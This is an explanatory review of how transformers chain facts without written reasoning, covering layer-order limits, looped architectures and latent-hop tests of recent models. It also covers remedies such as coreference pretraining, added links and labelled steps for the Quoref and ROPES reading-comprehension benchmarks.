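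A transformer can use one fact to look up a second only if it stores the first in an earlier layer. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so storage order alone should not cause complete failure. Balesni and colleagues still tested this by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance.

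They also added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity (Hay) in one of its middle layers while it processed the two-hop question. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, and its answers did not improve. Rewarding the intermediate step therefore does not always fix the problem with scoring only answers, although this term rewarded the model only for finding Hay, not for using Hay to look up the city.

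The models did much better when one of the two facts was real. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on 17 sets of facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", with an invented person and a real language, and asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything down first. If it had always joined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 64 percent correctly (0.99 × 0.65), so it joined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

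Balesni and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference. They suspect that a model represents Hay differently as an answer (to "Who is Russ married to?") and as a starting point (in "Where was Hay born?"), and that the first representation does not work for the second lookup. Scala appears in both roles in many texts, so pretraining may have connected the two representations. This could also explain why Yao and colleagues' model succeeded. By their design, each fact in the two-hop chains appeared in about ten training questions on average, so the model was trained to use it in a chain. In the invented-spouse experiment, the facts about the 243 test people were never part of a chain in training.

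A Quoref question differs from these cases because the facts about Arieh and Fania are in the passage, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Balesni and colleagues tested this situation too. They put the two facts into the prompt, along with the facts for ten other items, and asked Llama 3 the two-hop question without any fine-tuning. This time it scored above chance, probably because attention can reach both facts directly when they are in the text, so the model doesn't need to look anything up in its parameters. It also scored above chance after fine-tuning on documents that contained both facts, but in that case it could have learned to associate Russ with Showing without going through Hay.

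The question about Arieh's wife is closer to the conditions in which Llama 3 had some success than to the one in which every model failed, so the complete failure on pairs of invented facts can't by itself explain RoBERTa's errors on Quoref. It does show that a model much larger than RoBERTa can be fine-tuned on hundreds of two-hop questions with correct answers and still be unable to answer a new one.

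## How many steps can a model take before it writes its answer?

When they had to recall every fact from training and couldn't write anything down, the strongest models of early 2026 could often take two steps and sometimes three. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can take about four or five under the same conditions. Models can take more steps when the facts are in the prompt, as most are in Quoref. Researchers have not measured the limit directly for the BERT and RoBERTa models of 2019 to 2022, but indirect evidence suggests those models had enough layers for most Quoref questions.

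### Why the order of the layers matters

Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Following a link takes at least one layer, so a network with 12 or 24 layers can follow only a limited number of links before it has to answer. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it is asked for the capital of Hamlet's country and first writes "Denmark", that word becomes new input at the lowest layer, and the model can use every layer again to find the capital. An extractive model outputs only the start and end positions of its answer, so it gets a single pass.

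The limit can be tighter for stored facts, because the layers that can look up a fact may come before the point where the model needs it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, but it can look up Hamlet's country only in layer 9 and Denmark's capital only in layer 6. By the time it has found Denmark, it has already passed layer 6. It would answer both parts correctly when asked separately and still get the full question wrong.

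As a rough calculation, if the model can look up each fact in just one random layer, a two-hop question has its facts in the right order about half the time, as Balesni and colleagues pointed out. Three hops need one particular order out of six (17 percent), and four hops need one out of 24 (4 percent). If each fact is available in two layers, the chance for a two-hop question rises to 83 percent, because the order fails only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which is one arrangement in six.

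### Bridge entities that arrive too late

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave ordinary pretrained models phrases such as "the mother of the singer of [song]." They checked whether the model internally recalled the singer (the first hop) and whether stronger recall led to a better answer about the mother (the second hop). On average, they found substantial evidence for the first hop and moderate evidence for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

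Yang, Kassner and colleagues later ran a test that excluded questions a model could answer by shortcut. When the models could answer each part of a question separately, the best ones got about 80 percent of the full questions right if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 percent if it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. How easily a model can use a particular kind of entity as the starting point for the second hop must also matter.

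In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found that models usually worked out the bridge entity in early layers and the final answer in later ones. When a model got a question wrong, they tried to correct it by running it again with a vector from a later layer inserted into an earlier one, a method they called back-patching. In the Hamlet example, this would put the vector for Denmark below the layer that stores Denmark's capital, giving the model another chance to look it up.

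Back-patching corrected some wrong answers, including more than half of them in the most favourable case. It adds no facts, so in those cases the model must already have had the information it needed. The figure is generous, though, because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any of many pairs of layers worked. Some of those successes may be luck, and a model answering by itself has no way to select the right pair.

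### One query, layer by layer

Pretrained models are hard to study this way because nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in their training data. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids this by training a small, eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on invented facts. The facts link 2,000 entities through 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. The model was trained on all of them as single statements.

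The researchers then joined pairs of facts into two-hop training questions, using 38,000 of the facts and leaving the other 2,000 out of all these questions. The training set had 273,600 two-hop questions, each made up of an entity and two relations, followed by the answer. With real words in place of the codes, one question would be "Hamlet, country, capital" and its answer would be "Copenhagen".

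To see what the model had worked out at each layer, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and converts its vectors into probabilities for each possible word:

p<sub>*l*</sub>(*x* | *t*) = softmax(*E*<sup>T</sup> LayerNorm(*h<sub>l</sub>*(*t*)))

Here *h<sub>l</sub>*(*t*) is the vector of token *t* after layer *l*, LayerNorm rescales it, and *E* contains one vector for every word *x* in the vocabulary. In terms of the Hamlet example, the trained model works like this:

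1. In layers 1 to 5, the vector at the word "country" comes to represent Denmark. The model reads from left to right, so this position has access to "Hamlet" and "country" but not to "capital".
2. Over the same layers, the vector at the word "capital" still mostly represents that word.
3. From layer 6 on, attention carries Denmark from the "country" position to the "capital" position. There the probability of "capital" falls and the probability of "Copenhagen" rises.
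4. After layer 8, the model outputs "Copenhagen".

The researchers confirmed the third step by blocking attention from "capital" to "country". Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy almost to zero, while blocking it in the lower layers made almost no difference.

For a single fact such as "Denmark, capital", the model finds Copenhagen in the lower layers, and blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 does little harm. The upper layers only turn the result into an output. A linear formula predicts the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to do a lookup.

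After 3,000 training steps, the model already gave Copenhagen a high probability before it had formed a clear vector for Denmark, so it had probably memorised the answers to whole questions. It learned to combine facts much later in the run, which took 3.5 million steps.

To find out what had changed, the researchers replaced the vector for Denmark in one question with the vector for Denmark from an unrelated fact. At first this usually ruined the answer. It did so less often as training went on, and the model's accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The model seems to have become able to combine facts as it settled on one way of representing each entity, regardless of how it had reached that entity.

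### Facts that never appeared inside a chain

Each test question combined two facts in a new way, but the questions differed in whether each fact had appeared in any training chain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for a version of the model that reuses its layers.

| Hamlet's country | Denmark's capital | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in training chains | used in training chains | 100 | 100 |
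| never in a chain | used in training chains | over 80 | 97 |
| used in training chains | never in a chain | close to 0 | 97 |
| never in a chain | never in a chain | close to 0 | 84 |

The ordinary model fails whenever the fact it needs for the second hop never appeared inside a chain during training, even though it can state that fact when asked for it alone. It learned to look up such facts only in its lower layers, starting from a word such as "Denmark". A two-hop question requires the same lookup in the upper layers, starting from a vector that represents Denmark, and training never required this for these facts.

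A shortage of layers can't explain this result, because the same eight layers are enough when the second fact has appeared in other chains. The researchers then trained only the upper layers of the finished model on the 2,000 left-out facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. This took less than an hour of computing and included no new two-hop questions, but accuracy on both failing groups rose substantially.

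In the eight-layer model, the researchers measured the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had suspected between an entity as an answer and as a starting point. They compared the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 with its vector at layer 1, when it appears as an ordinary word. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003, so when the model has worked out "Denmark" as an answer, the upper layers receive a vector almost unrelated to the one for "Denmark" as a word in the text.

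### Running the same layers twice

The looped model runs every input through its four layers twice. It does eight layers of computation, like the ordinary model, with half the layer parameters. The same layers look up "Denmark, capital" from the words and handle the second pass, so the model has only one place to store that fact. Its internal vector for Denmark also has to resemble the vector for the word, or the lookup would fail. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose from −0.003 to 0.81.

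Looping also removes the problem of order, because the first pass finds the bridge entity before the second pass reaches the layer that stores the second fact, whichever layer that is. By the same reasoning, *k* passes are enough for *k* hops, however the facts are spread over the layers.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In an appendix to the paper, the looped model scores about 80 percent, not 97, when only the first fact was new to chains, and about 60 percent, not 84, when both were. With a Llama-style design, accuracy with two such facts was 54 percent. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 66 percent for the GPT-2 design and 62 percent for the Llama design. All of these scores are still far above those of the ordinary model, which were close to zero.

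The researchers also tried to get the same effect without sharing layers. They fed single facts into layer 5 of an ordinary model during training so that the upper layers would learn them separately. The model then answered almost every question whose second fact had not appeared in a training chain, but only about 6 percent of those whose first fact had not. Training the two halves separately raised the 6 percent to 25. Storing each fact in both halves of the network was therefore a poor substitute for reusing the same layers.

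A model that reuses its layers in a loop still needs enough layers in total. A four-layer model in which two layers shared weights with the other two reached only about 10 percent accuracy when neither fact had appeared in a multi-step question during training. Deeper versions, with up to 24 layers, did better and learned faster.

Looped language models already exist outside the laboratory. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs each token through 22 layers twice, for a total of 44. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192. The idea dates back to 2018. Looping saves memory because the model has fewer parameters, but it saves hardly any computing time, since each pass takes as long as running the same number of separate layers. Nanbeige's developers tried more than two passes and found that the gains were small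 and training became less stable.

### How far large models get without writing

In a January 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions. GPT-4, one of the older models tested, correctly answered 9.7 percent and 3.9 percent. No model scored much above chance on four-hop questions.

The questions make shortcuts difficult. Many use a number as the bridge, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?", so a model is unlikely to have read the starting point and the answer together. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The test also excludes phrases like "the 17th US president", which appear so often next to Andrew Johnson's name that identifying him hardly counts as a hop.

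The 60 percent score for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain than the others because Google offers no way to turn off the model's written reasoning. The test supplied the beginning of the model's reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. If the service sometimes hid the reasoning, the score is too high.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers 1 to 300 between the question and the request for an answer. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17 to 31 percent on two hops, but only from 5 to 7 percent on three. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

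Extra words add no layers to an ordinary transformer. A vector can pass information only to a higher layer, at its own position or a later one, so the longest possible chain of steps is the same with or without the counting. But the extra positions give the model more room to work in parallel, for instance to look up several candidate facts at once or to try the same lookup in more than one place. If this is why the counting helped, part of the models' limit was how much they could look up, not how many steps they could take in a row.

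A companion test also points to a limit on how many steps a model can take. Models had to add up several unrelated facts, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades. A model can look up these facts at the same time and combine them only at the end. Models did considerably better at this than at chaining the same number of facts.

How well known the facts are also matters. When the questions covered more familiar facts, Claude Opus 4 got 52 percent of the two-hop questions right, up from 31 percent. (Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60 to 53 percent, possibly by chance.) So models often seem to fail two-hop questions because they recall one of the facts too slowly, which leaves fewer layers for the next step.

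### GPT-6 Astra

Subramani wrote 24 questions to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were instructed to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. One group of questions is particularly useful because each question adds one link to the previous one. They all start from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

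| How the question identifies the city | Astra (% correct) | Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| the capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

These questions have three, four, five and six steps by a plain count. Einstein's birthplace is a famous fact, and Astra did fairly well when the question supplied it. The fall from 62 to 20 percent is also too large to be chance, with 50 runs of one question and 20 of the other. The most likely reason is that six steps were too many for Astra. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

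The questions are few and hand-written, and running one 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how it would do on similar ones. Astra may also have skipped some steps, although Subramani thinks this unlikely for most of them. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks where it must answer immediately with a number. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. These suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes people, may have grown about tenfold.

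The reason for the difference is disputed. Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, according to Fortune (2026). Raschka noted in September 2026 that Pachocki's statement about depth neither confirms nor rules out a loop, since OpenAI could have doubled the number of ordinary layers. Raschka thinks a loop is very likely, but attributes most of Astra's quality to better training and data.

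Subramani suspects that looping helps much more than the factor of two suggests, because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and the vectors carried between passes hold far more information than a single written word. The eight-layer experiment offers some support. The looped and ordinary models had the same depth, but only the looped one could answer when the fact for the second hop had never appeared in a chain.

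However, that experiment used invented facts and tiny models. Ordinary pretraining exposes a large model to many facts in many kinds of chain, which may already provide much of the benefit of a loop. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of Astra's loop from the effect of better training without two versions trained in the same way, one with a loop and one without. In his statement, Pachocki also did not specify whether the depth figure applies to one token or to a whole text. The difference matters because in some looped designs, late passes over one token feed early passes over the next, so the chain of computation can grow with the length of the text.

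### When the facts are on the page

A model doesn't have to find a passage's facts in particular layers, because attention can reach the passage from any layer. One version of the January 2026 test shows how much this helps. For each hop, the prompt contained a table of all the possible facts, such as every year and its Nobel laureate. With the question and tables repeated, and without writing any intermediate steps, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions.

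Without the tables, Opus 4.5 did worse on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which got 31 percent. Opus 4.5 clearly had enough layers for three steps, so its difficulty with the original questions was mostly recall. The tables are easier than prose because a model only has to match identical strings, while a passage that calls Fania "his mother" and then "she" makes every link harder to follow. The same reasoning should still apply to Quoref, where the passage contains the facts but sometimes omits a link between them.

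Stored facts may also be easier to use when the passage names the bridge entity. A prompt asking for "the capital of Hamlet's country" doesn't contain the word "Denmark", so the model can't start looking up the capital until it has worked out the country. The Beyoncé passage contains her name, so a model can retrieve what it has stored about her, including her surname, in its lowest layers, before it has determined that she is the person who went on a hiatus. The two lookups can then happen in parallel, which makes a fact available that would otherwise come too late. This is an inference from how transformers work, and none of these experiments tested it.

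In the plot about Arieh, however, the model can use the rule that a child's parents are usually married only after it has connected "mother" and "father" to the same "his". If a BERT fine-tuned on Quoref resolves coreference as late as the results of Tenney and colleagues suggest, it would have few layers left to apply the rule, find "she" in the sentence about Tel Aviv and mark the answer. This is the best argument that depth contributed to the failures on Quoref.

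The BERT whose parameters Zhang, Li and colleagues set by hand is evidence against this. With 12 layers, it solved logic problems of up to ten steps, with all the facts and rules in the text. So the network that researchers fine-tuned on Quoref could in principle have taken more steps than any of the questions about Arieh, Beyoncé or Henrietta require. Plain text is messier than those problems, and a step such as resolving a pronoun may take several layers, but ten steps leave a good deal of room for that. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test is further evidence, since modern models with billions of parameters fail at its two steps even with both facts in the prompt.

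Quoref scores are weak evidence that more layers let a model take more steps. The 24-layer BERT scored about five points higher than the 12-layer version, but it also has about three times as many parameters, and the gain may not have come from questions that need an extra step.

BERT and RoBERTa also differ from the models in these experiments in ways that could raise or lower the limit. They process the question and passage together in both directions, so a vector at any position can use the whole text from the first layer. Left-to-right models can't do this, which may be one reason repeating the question helps them. But BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller and probably store each fact less redundantly, so a stored fact is more likely to be in the wrong layer.

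Back-patching works on any transformer, so researchers could rerun the Beyoncé question on RoBERTa with the vector for "Beyoncé" moved from a late layer to an early one. If the answer changed to "Knowles", the model had probably identified Beyoncé too late to look up her surname. If no pair of layers changed the answer, the model more likely never encoded that the answer should be a last name.

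## Which remedies narrow the gap, and what do they reveal about its cause?

Helping a model link mentions of the same entity raised its Quoref score by up to about four points, but some of that gain came from extra training unrelated to coreference. On ROPES, where a model has to apply a stated rule to a new situation, splitting a question into steps raised scores by six points or more in some tests, but by only two to three points on the official test set.

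Each remedy also tests an explanation for the gap. If a model improves when researchers supply the coreference links, missing links were probably part of the problem. But a remedy usually changes something else too, such as the amount of training, so the result means little without a good comparison.

### Practice at finding repeated mentions

Ye and colleagues suspected that ordinary word prediction gives a network too little practice linking distant sentences, because nearby words are usually enough to fill a blank. So in the extra pretraining for CorefBERT, they included blanks that a model can fill by finding another mention of the same thing.

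They first used a tagging tool to find the nouns in a passage and grouped the identical ones. If "Claire" occurs twice, they may blank out one occurrence and train the model to recover it by pointing to the other, instead of choosing from the whole vocabulary. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the blanked token, the probability of copying from token *j* is

P(*j* | *i*) = exp((*V* ⊙ *h<sub>j</sub>*) · *h<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp((*V* ⊙ *h<sub>k</sub>*) · *h<sub>i</sub>*)

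Here *V* is a trained vector that weights each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. For a word of several tokens, the model multiplies the probabilities for the first and last token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability on all the other occurrences of the noun, so the model can point to any of them. Four out of five blanks were still ordinary ones, to preserve the model's general skills.

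Ye and colleagues started from the published BERT and RoBERTa models and trained them for another 33,000 steps on Wikipedia. The table gives F1 on the Quoref test set after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original pretraining | With coreference pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 68.6 | 73.0 | 4.4 |
| BERT, larger | 74.0 | 76.9 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 82.1 | 82.8 | 0.7 |

The gain shrinks as the original model gets better. A control experiment suggests that much of the gain came from leaving next-sentence prediction out of CorefBERT's extra training. In this task, which was part of BERT's original pretraining, the network judges whether one piece of text follows another. When the researchers continued the smaller BERT's pretraining without it, using only ordinary blanks, F1 on the development set rose from 67.3 to 70.6. CorefBERT reached 72.3, so 3.3 of its 5.0 points came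 from a change unrelated to coreference. RoBERTa's developers had already dropped next-sentence prediction, which probably explains much of why RoBERTa gained so little. Its small gain is therefore weak evidence that it had already learned to link mentions.

The other 1.7 points are better evidence that the smaller BERT lacked practice at linking mentions. They came from the pointing objective, since masking repeated nouns without it gave a score of 70.0, slightly lower than ordinary masking.

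This training covers only some of the coreference links that Quoref requires. It can teach a model to connect one mention of "Fania" with another, but it never blanks out a pronoun, and Dasigi and colleagues found that 69 percent of the questions they read required resolving a pronoun. Ye and colleagues list pronouns as future work.

### Supplying the links during fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues supplied the coreference links directly, including those for pronouns. They used NeuralCoref, which clusters the mentions in a passage that refer to the same person or thing. In "Frankie calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit", one cluster contains "Frankie", "his" and "he", and another contains "his employers" and "them".

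The researchers then added one more attention layer on top of RoBERTa, in which tokens from the same cluster get a bonus. In the notation for BERT's attention heads, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* becomes

α<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d* + *m<sub>ij</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>l</sub>* / √*d* + *m<sub>il</sub>*)

where *d* is the length of the key vectors and *m<sub>ij</sub>* is the bonus, which is zero for tokens that don't share a cluster. A bonus of 1 would multiply a token's weight relative to unrelated tokens by *e*, or about 2.7. When the layer updates "he", more of the information in the vector for "Frankie" therefore reaches it.

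They also tried multiplying the attention scores instead of adding to them, and a version that uses a graph. In the graph, every token is a node, and edges connect tokens in the same cluster. Each node also has an edge to a global node that represents the whole passage. A graph network updates each token's vector from those of its neighbours:

*h<sub>i</sub>*′ = σ(*W*<sub>0</sub>*h<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*r*</sub> Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *N<sub>r</sub>*(*i*)</sub> (1/*c<sub>i,r</sub>*) *W<sub>r</sub>h<sub>j</sub>*)

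*N<sub>r</sub>*(*i*) is the set of token *i*'s neighbours along edges of type *r*, *c<sub>i,r</sub>* scales the sum, the *W* matrices are trained, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A final layer combines the result with RoBERTa's vectors.

Test F1 was 85.9 with the added bonus, 85.3 with multiplication and 85.2 with the graph. The three methods supply the same links and score within a point of each other, so the way the links enter the network seems to matter little.

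The contribution of the links themselves is harder to determine. All three versions score at least three points above the 82.1 that Ye and colleagues published for RoBERTa, but Huang and colleagues do not compare them with their own model trained without the links. Scores for the same pretrained model differ between teams by almost as much as this gain. For example, in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wu and colleagues report only 79.7 for the larger RoBERTa, with a simpler output stage.

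Individual examples suggest that coreference links can help. In one passage, two producers play a song to Rihanna and then tell Blanco on the phone that "she liked the song". To answer who liked it, a model only has to work out whom "she" refers to. CorefRoBERTa answered "Blanco", while the model with the attention bonus answered "Rihanna".

Another remedy is to write the coreference links into the text. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o mini replaces pronouns and abbreviations with full names before another model searches the documents and answers questions, and reports that this improves the answers. The same rewriting would be a useful test on Quoref. In the plot about Amos's parents, it would change "she" in the sentence about Tel Aviv to "Fania", but no sentence would state that Fania is Arieh's wife. If a fine-tuned model could then correctly answer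 how Arieh's wife dies, it had been missing the pronoun link. If it still named the wrong death, the more likely obstacle was inferring the marriage.

### Turning coreference data into questions

Ye and colleagues mention that, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on small coreference datasets did not improve their models on other tasks. Wu and colleagues had more success after rewriting such data as questions, which suggests that the format matters. They generated the questions from the coreference links in CoNLL-2012 as follows:

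1. Take a sentence with a mention that refers back to something, such as "The angel tied the dragon with the chain for 1000 years."
2. Have BART, a text-generating model, hide a noun phrase and write a question that the phrase answers: "what did the angel tie the dragon with for 1000 years?"
3. Keep the question only if the hidden phrase ("the chain") refers back to an earlier mention, and make the nearest earlier mention that isn't a pronoun ("a large chain") the new answer.
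4. Discard the question if the two mentions have the same wording.

This gave 18,906 questions, nearly as many as Quoref has for training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on these questions and then on Quoref. To check whether any extra questions would have the same effect, they repeated the procedure with 86,588 SQuAD questions, few of which depend on coreference. The table gives F1 for the tagging model of Segal and colleagues and for the larger RoBERTa.

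| Model | Extra training | Quoref test set | 200 new questions | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with tagging | none | 84.7 | 66.5 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa with tagging | coreference questions | 86.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| RoBERTa with tagging | SQuAD | 87.0 | 68.0 | 78.3 |
| RoBERTa, larger | none | 79.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| RoBERTa, larger | coreference questions | 78.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | SQuAD | 79.8 | 64.9 | 69.5 |

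With SQuAD as extra training, the tagging model scored 87.0 on Quoref, higher than it did with the coreference questions and higher than the 85.9 of the model with the attention bonus. So general practice at answering questions about Wikipedia passages may be a good part of what a model needs to score higher on Quoref. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same extra training raised F1 on the development set by less than a point.

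On the 200 new questions, which Wu and colleagues' student wrote to block known shortcuts, the tagging model gained 6.5 points from training on the coreference questions and only 1.5 from training on SQuAD. Training on linking mentions therefore gave this model a benefit that general training did not. The gain from coreference training was larger on the questions that the short-distance model could not answer (from 54.2 to 61.7) than on those it could (from 89.0 to 93.7), but a gap of 32 points remained between the two groups.

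The larger RoBERTa gained only about two points on the new questions and lost more than three on the contrast sets. The evidence for this remedy is promising but limited, because it comes from just 200 questions and only one model clearly improved.

In the questions Wu and colleagues built, the answer is always an earlier mention of the same entity. A model can learn from them to get from "she" to "Fania", but not from Arieh to Fania, because they are different people.

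### Marking the steps in the passage

The remedies described so far add practice or information about coreference, but fine-tuning still scores only the final answer. Dua, Singh and Gardner (2020), in *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension*, also scored some of the intermediate steps. They paid crowdworkers to highlight the mentions that lead to the answer in 2,000 of Quoref's training questions. Annotating ten questions took about five minutes and cost $1, whereas writing one new question cost about $0.70.

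They then trained XLNet to predict the highlighted words as well as the answer. One extra term in the loss penalises the model when its predictions differ from the highlighting. Another is the sum of its scores for all the words in the passage, which discourages it from highlighting everything. With a fixed budget, spending about 2 percent on highlighting gave the best results, and this covered around a tenth of the training questions. Spending much more on it left too little money for questions and lowered the score.

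The researchers also tested whether highlighting makes a model less dependent on shortcuts. About 65 percent of Quoref's answers are names that appear in the first sentence of the passage, so they built a training set of 5,000 questions with this bias and a test set in which half of the answers were elsewhere. XLNet trained on the biased set had an F1 of 61.8. Spending another $100 on questions with the same bias, roughly 140, raised it to 62.7, while spending the $100 on highlighting, enough for about 1,000 questions, raised it to 64.3. Highlighting also made the model's wrong predictions less concentrated on a few answers.

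This supports the idea that training on answers alone lets a model settle for a shortcut, since information about how to reach the answer reduced its reliance on one. The effect is small, though, and the comparison is about cost, so it doesn't show that highlighting one question teaches a model more than adding another.

Highlighting is also limited to words in the text. For the question about Arieh's wife, a crowdworker could highlight "his mother Fania" and "she", but not the rule that a child's parents are usually married.

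### Building the steps into the network

ROPES is a better test of the further step, because every question requires applying a general rule to a situation. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (by Jiangming Liu and colleagues) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa ranked the right answer first for 59.7 percent of the development set questions, but had it among its top three for 97.4 percent. The model could usually find the candidates, such as "category A" and "category B", but often chose the wrong one.

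Liu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's output stage with a fixed series of small components. For a question about which flowers are likelier to have bright petals, the components are meant to work like this:

1. One component picks out the important part of the question (bright petals) and summarises it in a vector.
2. The next uses that vector to find the relevant part of the background passage, which explains that bright petals attract pollinators.
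3. Another combines what the model has found so far and looks for the matching part of the situation, where animals spread the pollen of category B.
4. The last component scores the possible answers.

Nobody labelled these steps, so the components learned from the final answers alone. The table gives exact match.

| System | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Built-in steps | 67.8 | 57.8 |
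| Built-in steps, choosing among RoBERTa's top three answers | 71.4 | 57.4 |
| Several of these systems voting | 73.3 | 58.8 |

Liu and colleagues report cutting errors by 29 percent on the development set and 8 percent on the test set, but judging by the scores in the table, these figures come from different systems. The 29 percent matches a single system choosing among the top three answers, which cut test errors by only about 4 percent, while the 8 percent matches the voting system.

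The gain is probably smaller on the test set because fewer of its answers are noun phrases. Noun phrases make up about 85 percent of the answers in the training and development sets but only 47 percent in the test set, where many answers are phrases such as "more easily". When the researchers used other questions to choose the best version of the model, so that the development set was unseen data, the gain on it was still 7.2 points.

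The model improved without any new facts, so missing facts can't fully explain RoBERTa's errors. But the components also add layers to the network, and some of the improvement could come from the extra layers alone. Removing any one component lowered the score by 2 to 6 points, which we would expect whether the components help because of their specific design or only because they add layers.

### Labelling every step

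Ren, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation*, labelled the reasoning steps for 1,074 ROPES questions, about a tenth of the training set. In one example, the background explains that iodised salt prevents certain developmental difficulties. People in Salt village use regular salt, people in Sand village use iodised salt, and the question asks which village had more people with the difficulties.

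Their system has separate components that find the two villages, the cause (iodised salt) and the effect (the difficulties). Another component judges whether more of the cause means more or less of the effect, and another judges which village has more of the cause. The system combines these two judgements as follows:

P(Salt has more difficulties) = P(Salt has more iodine) × P(iodine increases difficulties) + P(Sand has more iodine) × P(iodine decreases difficulties)

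If the system is 90 percent sure that Sand village has more iodine and 80 percent sure that iodine decreases developmental difficulties, it calculates a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.74, that Salt village has larger difficulties. It then adds the sentence "Salt village has larger developmental difficulties than Sand village" to the text that a second RoBERTa uses to pick the answer.

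In a five-fold cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest, F1 rose from 71.1 for an ordinary RoBERTa to 77.5 for the system with steps. The difference was much larger when they trained on only the 1,074 labelled questions. RoBERTa then scored 53.9 and the system with steps scored 71.8, slightly more than RoBERTa scored with the full training set.

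Yao and colleagues found that a network needs many examples to learn multi-hop questions from answers alone. The ROPES result suggests that labelled steps reduce this need, probably because each component has only a simple task to learn. It also shows that small errors add up. The components were right about the comparison 83.8 percent of the time and about the direction of the effect 84.5 percent of the time. The combined judgement is right when both are right or both are wrong, which should happen 73 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and the measured figure was 74 percent.

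This remedy works because most ROPES questions compare two situations, so people could design the steps in advance. Ren and colleagues read 200 of the system's errors and found that some questions don't fit the design. In one case, the background is about fish but the question is about a mammal, so the reader needs a fact that the text doesn't contain, and dividing the task into steps doesn't supply it.

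### Writing the steps out

The sentence that Ren and colleagues' system adds to the text is a written intermediate result. A chain of thought also provides written intermediate results, but the model itself selects which steps to write.

To answer "How does Arieh's wife die?" directly, a model has to work out several links at once to give the right span high probability. If it first writes "Arieh's wife is Fania", it has two easier predictions to make. It has to name the wife in a family where the passage names the mother and father, and then find how Fania dies, which is close to an ordinary SQuAD question. By the argument of Prystawski and colleagues, training text probably covers each of these steps better than the jump from a husband to how his wife dies.

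Writing the name also gives the model a second pass through its layers, which a looped model gets without writing anything. And "Fania" is the word the passage uses, whereas later layers may not be able to match an internal vector for "Arieh's wife" to the text.

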